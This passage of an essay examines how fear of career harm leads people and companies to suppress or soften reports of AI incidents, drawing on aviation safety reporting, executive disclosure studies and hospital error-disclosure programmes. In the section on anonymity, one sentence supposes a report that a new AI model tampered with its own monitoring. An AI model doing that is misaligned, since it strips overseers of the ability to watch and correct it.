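# How Career Fear Shapes Whether Organizations Disclose AI Incidents

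## How an incident becomes a report, and what it can cost the person who reports it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Companies log incidents internally, some laws require them to notify a regulator, and public databases collect incidents reported in the press. The hope is that other developers will not repeat the mistake. The person best placed to report an incident often works for the organisation whose system failed. Career fear is the expectation that people who report an incident will lose their job, pay, promotion, licence or reputation. AI incident reporting is new, so most of the evidence about career fear comes from hospitals, aviation, cybersecurity and ordinary offices. People disagree about how much this fear explains the failure to report, and more sharply about the remedy.

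There is no settled definition of an AI "incident". *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) presents the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, are classed separately as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). According to the OECD's explainer, *Name it to tame it*, the drafters left room for each jurisdiction to decide which events to cover.

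Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that people report. The capture rate is the share of incidents that a reporting system records. A company with 50 incidents in a year and 20 entries in its log has a capture rate of 40%, but outsiders rarely know the total number of incidents. Injuries at work are also under-reported, and *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed twenty US studies of the problem. For injuries too, the process starts with the worker's own report.

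### From the engineer's screen to the newspaper

Imagine a company that sells clinics an AI agent for renewing prescriptions. After a software update, the agent renews 41 prescriptions that doctors had cancelled. Pharmacists catch 38 of them, but three patients take the tablets, and one spends a night in hospital with low blood pressure. The engineer who approved the update finds the pattern in the logs.

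A person who notices a possible AI incident has to decide whether it is worth mentioning. Automated monitoring does not remove this decision, since people reported 38.3% of the incidents in an analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. She could close the log and perhaps nobody would ever know. Reporting the incident first puts her reputation for careful work at risk. Being able to blame someone or something else seems to affect whether at least some people report. *Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007) found in an experiment that a chance to shift blame had a significant effect on American subjects' willingness to report bad news, but found no significant effect among Korean subjects.

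Next she decides whether to tell her manager. The manager writes her performance review and assigns the good projects, so reporting can hurt her career even if she isn't fired. An employee in *Breaking the silence*, a study of complaints about mistreatment at work, describes a colleague who reported a supervisor's verbal abuse and then had every small mistake put on file, received a lower rating, and was passed over for promotion. That complaint was about a person rather than an AI system, but a manager who resents an incident report could do the same things.

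Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from part-time MBA classes at one university. Thirty-four had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. When asked why, 22.5% mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or promotion, 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging their working relationships, and 25% thought speaking up would change nothing. Fear of being labelled counts as career fear under the definition above because it concerns a loss of reputation, but a sense of futility does not. One interviewee, at a non-profit, said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". The sample was small and the issues included pay and incompetent colleagues, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each reason would stop an AI engineer from reporting an incident.

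If she does tell her manager, he decides whether to log the incident and how severe to rate it. By logging it, he could lose his team's clean record, a launch date, and perhaps a bonus. Unlike a chat in the corridor, the entry also leaves a permanent record that auditors and opposing lawyers may read.

A severe enough entry goes to the company's lawyers and executives, who judge whether a law or contract requires the company to disclose it. A lawyer who advises disclosure risks losing the chief executive's trust, and the chief executive risks losing the job. If they decide to notify the regulator, whoever signs the notice takes a further risk, because an investigator may later compare it with the log. The regulator's staff then decide whether to investigate and how much to publish. They have little personal stake in the failure, but an official who does nothing with a warning may have to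 answer for it later.

The public may hear from the regulator, the company, or a journalist whom the patient's family has called. An editor chooses whether to run the story, and can lose some standing if it is wrong. The engineer again risks retaliation at this point, because executives reading bad press may want to know who talked. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they reported. The engineer can report confidentially, so that the recipient knows who they are but withholds it from others, or anonymously, so that even the recipient does not know. Neither protects the engineer much if only three people had access to the logs, because the source is then easy to guess. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the reporter's anonymity among seven basic choices in building a reporting system.

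### Two levels of fear, and a company's interest

The engineer fears her manager, while the chief executive fears dismissal by the board, a sell-off by investors and, if someone may have broken the law, prosecution.

Evidence on executives comes mainly from finance. If managers withhold bad news until too much accumulates but release good news immediately, share prices should fall more on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found this pattern. Outsiders can't see what managers know, which limits all such work. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, built a proxy for this knowledge from short interest, the volume of bets that a share will fall. They found that managers disclosed less bad news where the measure was higher, and noted that earlier studies conflict.

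Neither result proves that fear of losing the job is the reason. A study described in the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* comes closer. It found that chief executives with severance agreements in the top half, worth about $8 million, released bad news as promptly as good news. Smaller packages did not remove the delay. Companies that grant generous severance may differ in other ways, and the news concerned earnings rather than harm to people. Still, the study is direct evidence that executives disclose bad news sooner when they have less to lose.

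The company has its own reasons to stay silent, separate from any employee's fear of losing a job. Even if the engineer and the chief executive could never be fired, the patient could still sue and clinics could still cancel their contracts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds another motive, the worry that a report will expose intellectual property. So a remedy that eases the engineer's fear may get her report to the legal department but no further.

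### Distorted reports

When a report is suppressed, the incident never appears in the log. A distorted report is late, incomplete, or understates the incident's severity or cause, and counting reports will not reveal the distortion.

The manager can delay a report without lying, by waiting until the fix is in so that the first entry already reads "resolved". Official forms leave some room for this. The European Commission's draft template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that it does not formally define them. If "detection" is taken to mean the day the lawyers agreed there was an incident, rather than the day the engineer noticed the problem, the recorded date can be several weeks late.

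Accounts of an incident tend to become milder as they move up an organization. An engineer might write that an AI agent renewed cancelled prescriptions and a patient went to hospital, while the summary two levels higher mentions "renewal mismatches, now mitigated". Research on software projects has found the same pattern. Carrier Management (2014), summarising 14 studies, reports that many employees put a positive spin on what they tell senior management, mainly because senior management has power over them. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a study that found bias, generally optimistic, in more than 60% of the status reports it examined. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recounts that outside consultants gave a clear warning about the US government's health insurance website in late March 2013, before it launched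 that year, and that some White House officials reportedly had a briefing on the warning in April. Some lawmakers said that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The software studies don't show whether incident reports are more or less biased than project status reports. Injured patients are more frightening to report than missed deadlines, which could make the bias worse or make people more careful.

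A narrow reading of the definition can also keep an incident from being reported. Some legal duties to report begin only at serious harm, and it may be unclear whether one night in hospital is "serious" harm to health. Perset and Aranda concede that seriousness depends heavily on context. The company might also log the 41 renewals as 41 small events, 40 of them harmless. Perset and Aranda allow that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, but someone has to consider them together, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

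Companies may also route an investigation through lawyers. In American law, attorney-client privilege and a related protection for material prepared for litigation can keep an investigation out of an opponent's hands. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about what companies do after a cyberattack. Lawyers often run the response, and they frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict who inside the company may see the conclusions, and refuse to share written findings with insurers, regulators or police. Increasingly, they ask for no final report at all. The Stack quotes a former investigator from the study who spent two or three days arguing with lawyers over whether the report could call a specific server vulnerable.

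All of this could have happened without anyone fearing for their job. The lawyers were protecting the client, and the client's own engineers lost the chance to learn what had gone wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is no reason to think AI will escape the same pattern. That is a prediction, but a company has at least as much reason to call a lawyer when a patient is hospitalised as when its customer list is stolen.

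### A simple model of the choice

The engineer's decision can be put as arithmetic. The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. She reports when

**V > (p_r − p_s) × L**

V is the dollar value she puts on reporting, whether out of conscience, concern for patients, or any other motive. The chance that someone punishes her is p_r if she reports and p_s if she stays silent. L is the career loss from punishment.

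Suppose p_r, the chance that she is punished for reporting, is 0.30. If she stays silent, there is a 0.10 chance that someone discovers the incident and her part in hiding it, and a 0.90 chance that she would then be punished, so p_s is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Let L, her loss if punished, be $400,000, say from a long spell out of work and forfeited shares. The threshold is (0.30 − 0.09) × $400,000 = $84,000. She will report only if doing so is worth more than $84,000 to her, and for many decent people it would not be.

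If p_r falls to 0.05 and the other values stay the same, the threshold becomes (0.05 − 0.09) × $400,000, or −$16,000. Reporting is then the safer choice, even for someone who doesn't care about the patients.

| What changes (L stays at $400,000) | p_r | Chance of discovery | Punishment once discovered | p_s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | $84,000 |
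| Managers rarely punish people who report | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −$16,000 |
| Managers forgive hiding as well | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | $18,000 |
| Managers punish all incidents harder | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | $120,000 |
| Managers punish only hiding harder | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | $80,000 |
| Auditors find more hidden incidents | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −$24,000 |

Penalties for an incident affect the decision to report differently from penalties for hiding one. A penalty for the incident falls on whoever was involved once it comes to light, which is certain if someone reports it but happens only one time in ten if no one does. Harsher penalties for incidents therefore raise p_r a good deal and p_s only slightly, and the threshold rises to $120,000. A penalty for hiding an incident does not change p_r, but it has little effect while discovery is rare. Making punishment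 certain for those the company catches moves the threshold by just $4,000, whereas better detection makes it negative.

Legal scholars have long analyzed when wrongdoers, including companies, will report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) presents a formal model in which a wrongdoer who confesses exchanges an uncertain sanction for a certain one. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends high penalties, with reductions for firms that detect and report misconduct. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) argues that a company will report its employees' crimes only if reporting lowers its expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If the law holds the company liable whatever it does, helping prosecutors can simply make a conviction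 more likely. These arguments concern wrongdoing, whereas an engineer who reports an AI incident may have made only an honest mistake, or none.

Her real odds of retaliation are hard to know. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation and that fear of it was a deterrent in over 40% of cases. But those people blew the whistle, and telling her own manager is probably much safer. In any case, she acts on her own guess. Milliken and colleagues liken the decision to an expected-utility calculation and warn that fear inflates the perceived risk. If she believes p_r is 0.50 when it is really 0.30, her threshold is $164,000.

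There are four views of the remedy, three of which would change the inequality. The first is to lower p_r by removing blame, through a just culture (a rule under which an organisation does not punish honest error but does punish recklessness and deliberate harm) or a safe harbour (a legal promise not to use a report against the person who made it, if the report meets set conditions). The second is to compel disclosure and raise p_s, by making concealment easier to detect and penalising the people responsible more heavily. The third is to protect and pay insiders, which would reduce L or add a reward for reporting. The fourth view is that the main causes of silence lie outside the model.

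These can be combined. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that EU aviation rules join a duty to report with a just culture and the removal of identities from reports. The fourth view is the hardest to fit in. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, separates "defensive" silence, in which a worker weighs the risks and keeps quiet, from "acquiescent" silence, in which the worker would like to speak but expects nothing to change. The model can represent futility as a low V, but it leaves out other causes because it assumes that the engineer has recognised the incident, knows where to report it and has time to write it up.

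## The case for reporting without blame

The argument for removing blame starts with the person closest to an error, who knows the most about it but will tell all of it only if telling is safe. For example, an engineer who approved a faulty prescription update may have skipped a test because the dashboard was green, or confused two settings with nearly identical names. Anyone trying to prevent the next incident needs these details, but no log contains them, and she can leave them out without lying.

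Advocates of blame-free reporting also argue that punishing honest mistakes achieves little. Managers can deter people from cutting corners because that is a choice, but nobody chooses to mishear an instruction, so punishing someone who did mostly teaches colleagues to keep quiet. The pilot who wrote CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* once flew through a corner of restricted airspace in California after another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Radar could show where the aircraft went, but only the pilot could say what the message had sounded like in the cockpit. The pilot sent that account to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the American programme that most of these advocates have in mind.

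### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in Virginia in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early to 1,800 feet and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

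The warning reached only United's pilots because there was nowhere else to send it, so career fear doesn't seem to have caused this failure. The system that followed had to provide a channel between companies and also make people willing to use it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can fine or suspend them, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that it was the wrong agency to receive the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". So the FAA pays for the system, and NASA, which does aviation research and cannot punish pilots, runs it. NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976.

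Anyone can file a report, on paper or online. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, looking first for crimes and accidents. NASA forwards those reports with the names attached, sending crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). For other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter as a receipt without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. This lets analysts follow up with reporters without leaving NASA a record of their names that it could later disclose. Selected reports enter a public database. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached this confidentiality under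 NASA's management.

The FAA also offers a safe harbour. It regards a report to NASA as a sign of "a constructive attitude", and although it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident, and no sign that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
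- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA will not ask NASA for a pilot's report or use it as evidence, but it can still act on what it learns from radar or a witness. A finding of violation can stand even when the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot who has received a waiver once may have to wait five years to qualify for another.

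The model in the first section shows why this works so well on self-interested people. Suppose p_s, the chance of punishment for staying silent, is again 0.09. For a pilot who files and meets the conditions, p_r, the chance of punishment for reporting, is zero, because the FAA cannot learn of the violation from the report and waives the penalty if it learns some other way. If a suspension would cost the pilot $50,000, an invented figure like the others, the threshold is (0 − 0.09) × $50,000, or −$4,500, which means that filing, which is free, saves the pilot $4,500 on average. The reports probably overrepresent mistakes that a controller noticed, because a pilot has more reason to seek protection for those than for mistakes nobody noticed.

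People do use the system. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. In April 2026, NASA said the system usually received more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, fewer than usual, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics.

NASA has no authority to fix hazards itself, so it sends alerts to those who do. It sent 36 that February. Many concern mundane hazards that nobody would hold an inquiry into. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint, enlarge and move an "X" marking a stretch of pavement that crews might mistake for a taxiway. According to NASA, an FAA office also promised to correct two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern. NASA says its reports contributed to a broader change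 too, the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

### Just culture and the European duty to report

The American waiver binds only the FAA. An airline that learned of a pilot's mistake could still discipline the pilot, whose main protection is that the airline never sees the report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) restrains employers too, and it makes reporting compulsory. It has applied since November 2015, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

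The regulation is based on just culture, which it defines as a culture that does not punish front-line workers for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The outcome alone does not determine whether someone should be punished. A junior engineer who follows the release checklist and still ships a fault that puts a patient in hospital has made an honest error. A senior colleague who disables the checks to meet a deadline may have been grossly negligent even if no one gets hurt.

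Just culture, by definition, still allows blame for some conduct, though it is sometimes taken to mean that nobody is ever to blame. It is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which conduct deserves blame, usually after harm has occurred and with hindsight. The engineer must therefore decide whether to report before she knows whether her employer will blame her.

The duty to report falls on individuals, including captains, people who design or maintain aircraft, air traffic controllers and ground handlers. They must report listed types of event within 72 hours of learning of them, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to pass the report on to the authorities. They can report anything else through a voluntary channel. Because the first report goes to the organisation that could fire the reporter, each organisation must appoint people to handle reports independently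 and keep the reporter's identity confidential.

Article 16 of the regulation contains the main protections. The version that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, *Protection of the information source*, bars employers from subjecting staff to "any prejudice" because of information in a report. The regulator may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it learned of only through a report. In disciplinary proceedings, nobody may use the report against the reporter or the people it mentions. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct or serious disregard for an obvious risk. Employers must write a just culture policy after consulting staff representatives. Staff can complain to the regulator if an employer breaks the rules.

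According to the regulation's preamble, people who have a duty to report an event and deliberately fail to do so should lose their protection and face penalties. In the model, this both lowers p_r and raises p_s. Under the preamble, organisations should also tell people what happened as a result of their reports, on the grounds that feedback encourages reporting. This addresses the belief that reporting is futile, which neither a waiver nor a penalty can do.

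An airline employee who is protected from punishment by the airline may still worry about being taken to court. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may investigate an event that the aviation regulator has agreed not to pursue. The preamble also preserves the right of third parties to sue, although countries may extend the protection to civil and criminal cases.

### Carrying the design over to AI

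Writers on AI governance have taken different ideas from aviation. Some want a safe channel for individual employees. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns, and a separate one for users and others affected by the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report.

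Other proposals would reassure the company. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) observes that disclosing an incident harms a developer's reputation, so a developer has little reason to disclose if it cannot trust competitors to do the same. It suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party until regulators can require more. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending it to all types of incident. In return, it would offer safe harbours, and perhaps liability protection or "good faith" credits for firms that disclose near misses.

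A company that is immune from fines can still fire the engineer who reports an incident, so she needs protection of her own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* prioritizes protecting the reporter and suggests that Article 73 could follow the approach of Regulation 376/2014. That regulation shows that one law can both require reporting and protect the reporter, but we can't tell from its wording whether crews trust that protection.

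A bolder step would be to separate reporting from liability altogether. The European Union's aviation regulation states that the sole objective of reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents, "and not to attribute blame or liability". If the EU AI Act followed the same principle, investigators in the prescription case would collect the engineer's account to learn what went wrong, and a court would decide separately who should pay. Lawyers would then have less reason to take over AI investigations and ask for no written report, as they do after cyberattacks.

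If the frankest account of the failure can't be used in court, the patient who spent the night in hospital may lose a case they deserved to win. Advocates can reply that without the protection the account would never exist, so the patient loses nothing. That reply is persuasive for what the engineer volunteers, but much less so for logs and test results, which exist anyway. The American rule for pilots suggests a sensible boundary, since it protects the report but leaves the FAA free to prove the violation from other evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect the engineer's statement and leave the logs open to the patient's lawyer.

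Advocates of adapting ASRS for AI also need to be clear about which events it covers. ASRS mainly handles near misses and small violations, and neither its confidentiality nor the waiver applies to accidents. Of the 41 wrongly renewed prescriptions, the 38 that pharmacists caught would suit such a system very well, but the hospital stay looks more like an accident. Most legal definitions of an AI incident, by contrast, depend on harm that has already happened, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near misses. An AI version of ASRS would therefore cover events that the reporting laws mostly leave out, but it would do little for someone afraid to report a death.

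### Voluntary reports cannot show how often incidents happen

The share of pilot errors reported to ASRS is unknown, because nobody knows how many errors pilots make. NASA also does not verify the reports. A rise in their number could mean more danger, more flights or more candour. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that when the count for 2023 passed 100,000, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers a separate voluntary scheme for charter and business operators, shows a drop from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. It lists the season, better compliance and better training as possible explanations, but also notes that people may simply be reporting less. If both a rise and a fall can be good news, the count does not measure safety. The clearest change in the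 ASRS figures, a fall of 39% between 2019 and 2020, coincided with the collapse of air travel in the pandemic.

Defenders reply that the system was never meant to measure how often incidents happen. A single report from the October 1974 flight, sent to every airline, might have saved the people on TWA 514. An analyst can find a confusing chart from one clear description of the confusion, without knowing the rate. This is a good reply, but it limits what anyone can prove about the system's effect. NASA accepts that the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

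Advocates should also be careful with the claim that blame-free reporting made flying safe. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that commercial aviation has become much safer over decades and that others attribute much of the progress to shared databases. But its example is the NTSB's public record, which specialist teams build through extensive investigation rather than by collecting voluntary reports. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and its incident databases span many industries. A country that adopted only voluntary reporting would leave out investigation, which may be the more important part of aviation's system.

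### Pilots still hide their health problems

Aviation has not solved the problem of fear, because many pilots are still not honest with their doctors. Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, so a diagnosis can end a career. In 2022, the neurologist William Hoffman and six other physicians published a survey of American pilots. According to *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, 2,111 of them (56.1%) had a history of avoiding health care, chiefly because they feared losing the certificate. For similar reasons, 994 (26.8%) had misrepresented or withheld information.

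The survey ran online from November 2019 to August 2021. The researchers included 3,765 of the 4,320 pilots who completed the consent form. Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023) describes recruitment through military clinics and advertisements on social media channels that pilots use. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents did not fly for a living. The sample was not random. Pilots with a grievance about the medical system may have been more eager to answer, while others may have distrusted even an anonymous form, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

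In *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, Hoffman, Patel and colleagues (2023) later compared the American results with a survey of 1,405 Canadian pilots and found almost the same rate of avoidance, 56% among the Americans and 55% among the Canadians. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* found that 72% of the 264 military pilots in the American survey had avoided care and 42.5% had withheld information in medical screening.

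*Mental health of airline pilots in France* provides the most useful result for this argument because it asked pilots what they would do if reporting could not harm their careers. In this survey of 1,220 airline pilots, 28.3% did not want to disclose psychological symptoms to their aviation doctor for fear of losing their certificate, but 54% were willing to report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that it would not affect their career. The question was hypothetical, and it is easier to say you would report symptoms than to do it. Even with a guarantee, a large share did not say they would report them.

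Supporters of blame-free reporting can also cite this evidence. Pilots report navigation errors to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, but a pilot who reports depression tells the system that decides whether they may fly, and the ASRS waiver doesn't apply. Pilots report thousands of errors but conceal their symptoms, as one would expect if protection matters. The comparison is only suggestive, because illness is more private than a navigation error and nobody knows how many errors go unreported. In 2024 an FAA advisory committee recommended a non-punitive way to disclose mental health conditions, one of 24 recommendations summarised in AOPA's *FAA publishes mental health recommendations*.

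The fear also seems greater than the risk. FAA's *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation* reports that only 0.1 to 0.2% of applicants who disclose a health issue and complete the process are ultimately denied, though it adds that getting approved can take a great deal of time and money. The figure excludes anyone who gave up along the way. A pilot who is grounded for a year before being cleared has good reason to warn friends, who will probably give that pilot's experience more weight than a statistic.

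These replies do not fully answer the objection. The FAA can forgive a wrong turn because the pilot is still fit to fly, but it cannot promise to ignore a seizure. Some AI incidents are like the seizure because they show that a product is unsafe to sell or that a team is not competent to run it. No safe harbour can guarantee that reporting such an incident will have no consequences. At most, it can guarantee that the consequences will be fair and less severe than those of concealment.

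### A smaller industry without licences

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of airline pilots send it reports every month, and any of them could have made a wrong turn on a taxiway. Anonymity is harder to protect in AI because only a few companies train the most capable models. A report that a new model had tampered with its own monitoring would let many readers guess the company, and the company could then use its access records to identify the person who reported it.

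One reply is to publish less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. Even then, it warns, someone could file carefully designed reports and compare them with the published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident. Removing the narrative would also be a serious loss, because it is what makes the aviation database valuable. "Communication error, no injury" would not have told anyone about the drowned-out words on the radio. A better reply is that only the group of largest developers is small. Far more organizations use AI than build it, including clinics, banks and schools, and their staff would be harder to identify. Engineers at the largest developers would need protection that works even when everyone knows who reported, as the European rules for aviation staff are meant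 to.

The lack of a licence is a harder problem. The FAA's promise is credible because the agency itself controls the penalty it waives. Nobody needs a government licence to train a model, and the engineer in the first section is afraid of her manager rather than a regulator. A legislature can forbid her employer to punish her, but that protects her less than a waiver protects a pilot, who keeps flying. If her company gives her a poor rating six months after her report, she may have to prove that the two are connected.

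AI regulators can fine companies, though, so they do have a penalty to waive. If they waived the fine for a promptly reported near miss, the engineer's manager and the company's lawyers would have less to lose when she brought them the logs, and so less reason to wish she had kept quiet. The waiver would not protect her directly.

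## What happened in medicine when blame was reduced or increased

Hospitals resemble AI companies more closely than aviation does. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug normally reports it to the hospital that employs her, often through a manager who also writes her appraisal, with no neutral body like NASA in between. Researchers can also compare what happened before and after hospitals and legislatures made the consequences of admitting an error milder or harsher, because the dates of those changes are known.

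### Why better-led units recorded more errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers measuring drug errors in hospitals. She wanted to know whether well-run teams made fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the paper she published in 1996.

Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and found 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

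Units whose staff thought highly of their manager had more recorded errors, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. A unit's error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with both its manager's coaching score and the quality of its working relationships, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

The number of errors a unit records equals the number it makes multiplied by the share it records. Suppose one unit makes 50 errors and records 20% of them, while another makes 30 and records 80%. The first records 10 errors and the second records 24, so the safer unit looks more than twice as dangerous. Edmondson concluded that something like this had happened, and that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors.

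Her best evidence came from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching score. For errors that also turned up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. If good managers' units had really made more mistakes, the charts should have shown the same pattern. The result remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

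With only eight units, one or two outliers could have changed these correlations substantially. The study is also weaker evidence about career fear than its fame suggests. The survey item closest to career fear was about whether the unit held mistakes against people, and its correlation with the error rate, 0.44, was not statistically significant. Nurses in the punitive units talked mostly about humiliation. One said her manager had made her feel "on trial", and Harvard Magazine quotes another who felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Edmondson called the idea that open units harmed fewer patients a speculation her data could not support, because nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made.

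### Telling the patient at Michigan

Edmondson's nurses were deciding whether to tell colleagues and managers about errors. Telling a patient carries a different risk, because the patient can sue. According to Benjamin (2025), the body that accredits American hospitals has required them to tell patients about unexpected outcomes since 2001. That same year, the University of Michigan Health System went further and began to admit fault and offer money.

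Under Michigan's programme, staff, patients, relatives or lawyers can alert the hospital to an injury. Risk managers with clinical experience investigate and tell the patient what they find. If the hospital made a mistake, it admits it and offers compensation; otherwise, it explains why it was not at fault and fights any claim. Previously, the hospital typically handed each claim to a defence lawyer.

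*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between July 1995 and September 2007. An "encounter" in the table is one hospital discharge or outpatient visit.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
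| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that the hospital paid | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Hospital lawyers had warned that admitting errors would invite lawsuits, but at Michigan it did not lead to a surge in them. It is less certain that the programme caused the fall in lawsuits, because the study had no comparison hospital. The state had also capped some malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling statewide for much of the period. The hospital's costs were about 39% below its own forecast, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

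The last row of the table shows that the hospital went from paying about 53 claims a year to about 32. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that there may have been fewer injuries, or that an honest explanation may have satisfied some patients. They also acknowledge that the drop may raise concerns that the hospital was not disclosing every error.

Fewer lawsuits save the hospital money, but they do not by themselves make a doctor's career safer. Michigan's practice of generally settling in its own name may have done more for individual doctors. It meant they rarely appeared in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals consult when they take on a doctor, so the next hospital was less likely to learn of a payment. Kachalia and colleagues warn that doctors may be less willing to settle at hospitals without this practice.

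Staff reports to the risk managers, including near misses and general concerns, rose nearly sixfold, from 2,660 in fiscal 2001 to 15,650 in fiscal 2008. The yearly figures make it hard to attribute this increase to the disclosure programme. Reports had already risen sevenfold in the three years before the programme, from 360 in fiscal 1998. The largest yearly increase, from 4,705 to 9,420, came in fiscal 2005, after the programme had been running in full for more than a year, and a simpler form or new software could have produced a jump like that. The figures do count against the worry that staff would stop reporting once they knew the hospital might tell patients about their mistakes.

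### Other hospitals had mixed success

The federal health research agency AHRQ funded several attempts to repeat Michigan's results. The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago had started its own version of Michigan's program in 2006. Its researchers compared the five years before the program with the seven years after. They found that staff filed significantly more reports of adverse events each quarter, while claims, legal fees and settlements all fell. They had no comparison hospital, but they tracked the figures over time, which makes it less likely that they mistook an existing trend for an effect of the program.

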